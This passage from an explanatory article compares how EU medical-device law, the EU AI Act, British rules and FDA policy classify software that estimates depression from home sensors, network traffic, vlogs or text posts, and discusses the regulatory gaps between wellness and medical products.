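The device's class determines who checks it. Makers of class I software can usually declare compliance themselves. Makers of higher-class software need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). The notified body examines the clinical evidence, and a four-person study like HOPE is unlikely to satisfy it.

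In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of medical device law that would change the rules for classifying software. Osborne Clarke notes that this could alter which products need review by a notified body. If a depression score dropped into class I, its maker could sell it without any outside check.

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which derive from older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). In February 2025 the British regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on digital mental-health tools. Two things determine whether a tool counts as a medical device: whether it has a medical purpose and how much the software does. An electronic leaflet about depression doesn't qualify, but software that analyses someone's data to detect the condition probably does.

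Britain classifies software more leniently, however. Software that only supports a clinician's diagnosis often falls into class I, although software that makes the diagnosis itself can fall into class IIa. A monitor that only supports diagnosis could therefore reach British patients without the assessment it would need in the EU. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes.

### What the FDA leaves alone

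In the United States, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but it has a general wellness policy for low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, for example by helping people manage sleep or stress. Congress has also removed healthy-lifestyle software from the legal definition of a device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease.

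The FDA recently moved the boundary between wellness products and medical devices. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to Whoop, which sells a fitness band, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop regarded this as a wellness feature, but the agency replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high blood pressure, so a disclaimer couldn't make it a wellness product. In January 2026 the FDA revised its policy to allow more such estimates if the maker offers them purely for wellness. The product may suggest that the user see a professional about an unusual reading, as long as it doesn't name a disease.

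Under that approach, an American version of Ada's app could probably tell her, "Your sleep has changed a lot this month, and you may want to talk to your doctor," and remain a wellness product. It would lose that status if it said "signs of depression," though her son might react to both messages in the same way.

Another exemption covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps a health professional reach a decision. The professional must be able to review the basis for the software's recommendation, and the software must not analyse a medical image or a pattern of signals from a sensor. Ada's monitor would not qualify because it analyses sensor patterns, and sending its alerts to her son would also disqualify it. Software that pointed a doctor to relevant entries in Ada's medical notes would be more likely to qualify.

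No product that detects depression from home movement, internet logs or vlogs appears to have FDA authorisation. The agency has authorised some products that come close:

- Rejoyn, which it cleared in 2024, is an app for adults who take antidepressants. It treats depression with exercises and lessons and doesn't detect it.
- Canvas Dx, which it authorised in 2021, helps doctors diagnose autism in young children, partly from home videos that trained analysts review. In a study of 425 children it gave a definite answer for only 32% and left the others undecided.
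- Oxehealth's camera system, which it also authorised in 2021, measures pulse and breathing in a room without touching the patient. The authorisation doesn't cover mood.

Canvas Dx is the most useful precedent because it shows that the FDA will consider software that assesses behaviour on video, and that such software can give no result when the evidence is poor. None of the depression classifiers described earlier was designed to do that. The Oxehealth example is a warning to buyers that a monitor can truthfully be labelled "FDA authorised" when the authorisation is for something else.

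### Two routes to "high-risk" in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another set of rules. It permits high-risk AI systems but requires their makers to manage risks, check the quality of training data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

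Product law is one way a depression monitor can be classed as high-risk AI. According to the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), medical AI is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires a notified body to assess it. A depression monitor in class IIa or above therefore qualifies, whatever data it uses.

Most smart-home equipment doesn't count as high-risk AI under the safety-component test. The European Commission gives the example of a thermostat that learns a household's routines. If it fails, people get a cold room or a high bill, so it isn't a safety component. Its data may reveal when a resident gets up at night, but the test covers only danger from a faulty product, not harm from what a working product reveals.

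A system can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, the pricing of life and health insurance, and emergency triage. The most relevant uses here are biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups by their biometric data, and it is high-risk if the groups reflect a sensitive trait such as health. Emotion recognition infers emotions or intentions from biometric data.

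The Act's definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's because it also covers data that can't identify anyone. The European Commission counts gait, voice, heartbeat, facial expression and the way someone types as biometric data, but not the words they type.

Two of its examples closely resemble a depression monitor. A system that detects early disease from patients' gait and sorts them by stage is high-risk biometric categorisation. A smartwatch that infers from voice and heart rate whether its wearer is sad or bored is high-risk emotion recognition, even if nobody else sees the result. The watch is an ordinary wellness gadget, so labelling a depression monitor a wellness product would not exempt it from this high-risk classification.

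The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks from the high-risk category, but never those that profile people, which includes evaluating their health from personal data. Having a nurse review each alert doesn't change the classification. Neither does putting the gait measurement and the mood estimate in separate programs, since the European Commission would assess them together. According to the Commission, forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the adverts encourage them.

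All this comes from a draft that won't bind the courts even when it is final. The consultation closed on 23 July, but some of the examples could still change before the final version, which Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, expects by the end of 2026.

### Is movement between rooms biometric data?

The Act defines biometric data as personal data resulting from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Ada's room log shows when she cooks and how often she gets up at night, which are aspects of her behaviour, so on a literal reading it might count as biometric data.

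The European Commission's draft describes behavioural biometrics more narrowly, as the distinctive characteristics of a person's movements, gestures and motor skills. A motion detector registers that somebody was in the kitchen but nothing about how they moved. According to the draft, software that tracks a suspect through transport ticket validations doesn't use biometric data either, even though it reveals where the person went. A log of active rooms therefore probably isn't biometric data.

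A software update alone could change that, because ordinary motion and door sensors can also pick up slower walking, and gait counts as biometric data. If Ada's company released an update that timed her walk from the bedroom to the bathroom and used it to estimate depression, an unregulated wellness product might become a high-risk AI system. A mattress sensor that picks up her heartbeat would raise the same problem. Wi-Fi sensing is hard to classify because the signal can reflect how people move as well as where they are.

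### Is depression an emotion or an illness?

The AI Act's preamble lists sadness as an emotion but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The European Commission adds that identifying whether someone is sick isn't emotion recognition. Depression is hard to classify under these rules because it has both emotional and physical symptoms. The PHQ-9 questionnaire covers feeling down, which sounds like an emotion, but also tiredness, sleep and appetite.

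Whether a company calls depression an emotion or an illness often makes no difference to whether its monitor is on the high-risk list. If the company calls it an illness, the monitor moves from one listed category, emotion recognition, to another, biometric categorisation, because health is a sensitive trait. The company could argue that a score from 0 to 100 doesn't put anyone in a category, but that argument becomes very weak once the app flags everyone above a cutoff.

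It matters much more at work and in education, where the Act bans inferring emotions but has no equivalent ban on inferring health.

### Five systems compared

The table applies if each system estimates depression and a company sells it in the EU. The last column applies if the system is also in class IIa or higher under the MDR.

| System | Biometric data? | High-risk if sold for wellness? | High-risk if sold as a medical device? |
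|---|---|---|---|
| Room motion sensors | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Radar gait analysis | Yes | Very probably | Yes |
| Traffic metadata | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Vlog video | Yes, if it uses the face or voice | Very probably, if it uses the face or voice | Yes |
| Text posts | No | Usually not | Yes |

Radar gait analysis is the clearest case because it is close to the Commission's example. But a company might report only that Ada "walks more slowly than last month" and leave her family to draw the conclusion. The draft is unclear on whether such a report is a statement about her health.

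Traffic metadata is probably outside the biometric categories. The Commission mentions click patterns and keystrokes, and a company might claim to recover something similar from very detailed traffic. But the one-minute blocks in the Connecticut study showed only when a student was online, not how the student typed or clicked.

Vlogs are hard to classify. The European Commission states that sorting people by their social-media activity isn't biometric categorisation, and that activity could include how often Ben posts or what he posts about. The exclusion doesn't cover measurements of his face and voice, even when they come from a social-media video. D-Vlog's first model used those measurements, but DepressionAgent did well using only transcripts. A company could therefore discard the picture and sound, keep the words and avoid the biometric categories with little loss of accuracy, but this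 would leave Ben no better off.

For the same reason, tools that analyse text posts don't count as high-risk emotion recognition, and nor do most chatbots that only read what people type. The Commission notes that an AI companion could become high-risk if its maker intends it to recognise emotions from voice or video calls. A text tool can also be high-risk because of how it is used. If an insurer bought a tool to score Ben's posts for depression and price his life insurance, the insurance entry in Annex III would apply. Osborne Clarke warns that the entry could also cover health-risk software whose maker never mentioned insurance, if that use was foreseeable and the maker didn't rule it out.

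General-purpose models are harder to classify. If a maker presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Anyone who turns a general system that is not high-risk into one that detects depression from faces can also take on the maker's legal duties. Neither rule does much about a suspicious partner who uploads one of Ben's videos to a chatbot at home.

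### At work, at school and at home

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The ban exempts systems with a medical or safety purpose. An employer might hope to use this exemption for a depression monitor, arguing that depression is an illness and the company wants to help.

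Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, the medical exception is narrow, and detecting burnout or depression at work or in education, for example, remains banned. This is sensible, since employees can't easily refuse and employers have their own reasons for wanting to know. But it is in tension with the later draft's remark that identifying sickness isn't emotion recognition, and a court may eventually have to reconcile the two.

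The ban also has a large gap, because the Commission applies it only to inferences from biometric data. A university would break the law if it analysed students' faces during online lectures to find out who was depressed. Students would have just as much reason to object if it analysed their network traffic instead, as the Missouri researchers proposed, but the ban probably wouldn't cover that. The GDPR would still apply.

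Elsewhere, the Act allows emotion recognition, but anyone who uses it must inform the people exposed to it. The same duty applies to biometric categorisation. These transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the Commission published guidelines on them (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). A company that screens the faces in public vlogs must therefore tell Ben now, before the high-risk rules start.

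Ada may get less from this duty because it falls on "deployers", and the Act's definition leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so her son doesn't have to tell her anything under this rule. If the company runs the analysis on its own servers and sends him the results, it could well be a deployer itself and would then have to inform Ada, her husband and perhaps her sister on Thursdays. It is unclear how the company could do that without a notice in the hall.

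### The new dates and the fight over medical devices

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The delay is partly because the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Makers need these standards because a product that follows them is legally presumed to comply.

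A device that estimates depression from a patient's face would qualify by both routes. The new regulation is clear that the device's maker should follow the assessment procedure in device law. It is less clear which starting date applies, so a cautious maker would prepare for the earlier one.

Makers also have an incentive to launch early. A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the cut-off date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to the European Commission. A company that starts selling Ada's monitor in 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, but it would probably lose that protection if it later added a depression score to what had been a fall alarm.

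The treatment of medical devices was among the most disputed parts of the law. They are listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so their makers must follow both the device rules and the AI Act. Products in Section B are mostly governed by their own industry's legislation. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to merge Section A into Section B, according to the Portuguese institute IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. The final regulation moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that AI medical devices that need outside assessment are high-risk.

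These rules may change. The Commission's December 2025 device reform would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The new European Parliament and Council regulation also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because device law already gives equal protection.

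### Too many rules, or too few?

MedTech Europe, the industry association, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI got an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical technology didn't. It wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. A small company that has already assembled clinical evidence for a notified body has some reason to resent preparing a second set of documents about the same software.

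The two sets of rules don't overlap completely, though. The AI Act deals specifically with bias, unpredictable behaviour and weaknesses in training data. Bias is a known problem in depression models. Europe could let makers submit one file to one assessor and still require that file to cover bias. Moving devices to Section B would be riskier, because protection would then depend on how much of the AI Act was eventually added to device law.

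Critics on the other side worry about products that face no assessment. Julian De Freitas and Glenn Cohen of Harvard argued in 2024 that AI wellness apps occupy a regulatory grey area, even though people use them for their mental health. Suppose two companies use the same room sensors and software. The company that advertises early detection of depression must prove that its product works, while the one that advertises "peace of mind for families" and shows a mood score doesn't have to prove anything to a device regulator. Ada's son would probably find the second product cheaper, and he might not realise that no device regulator had checked it.

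Every extra requirement on the first company gives companies more reason to use the second company's wording. That is a good reason to cut duplicate requirements, but cutting them wouldn't bring the second company under the rules. The AI Act does that only if the company uses biometric data, so a smartwatch that guesses its wearer's mood faces stricter rules than motion detectors in a flat that do the same.

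Regulators could instead look at what the software does. A reasonable test would be whether the maker trained or tuned it to predict a depression diagnosis or a score on a depression scale, whatever the maker calls the result. Regulation could catch harmless products, and Ada shouldn't need a certified medical device to find out how long she slept. This test would exempt a sleep tracker, because it reports hours and wasn't trained on a depression questionnaire. The mood score out of ten would be covered, so its maker would have to produce the same evidence as the competitor who used the word "depression".
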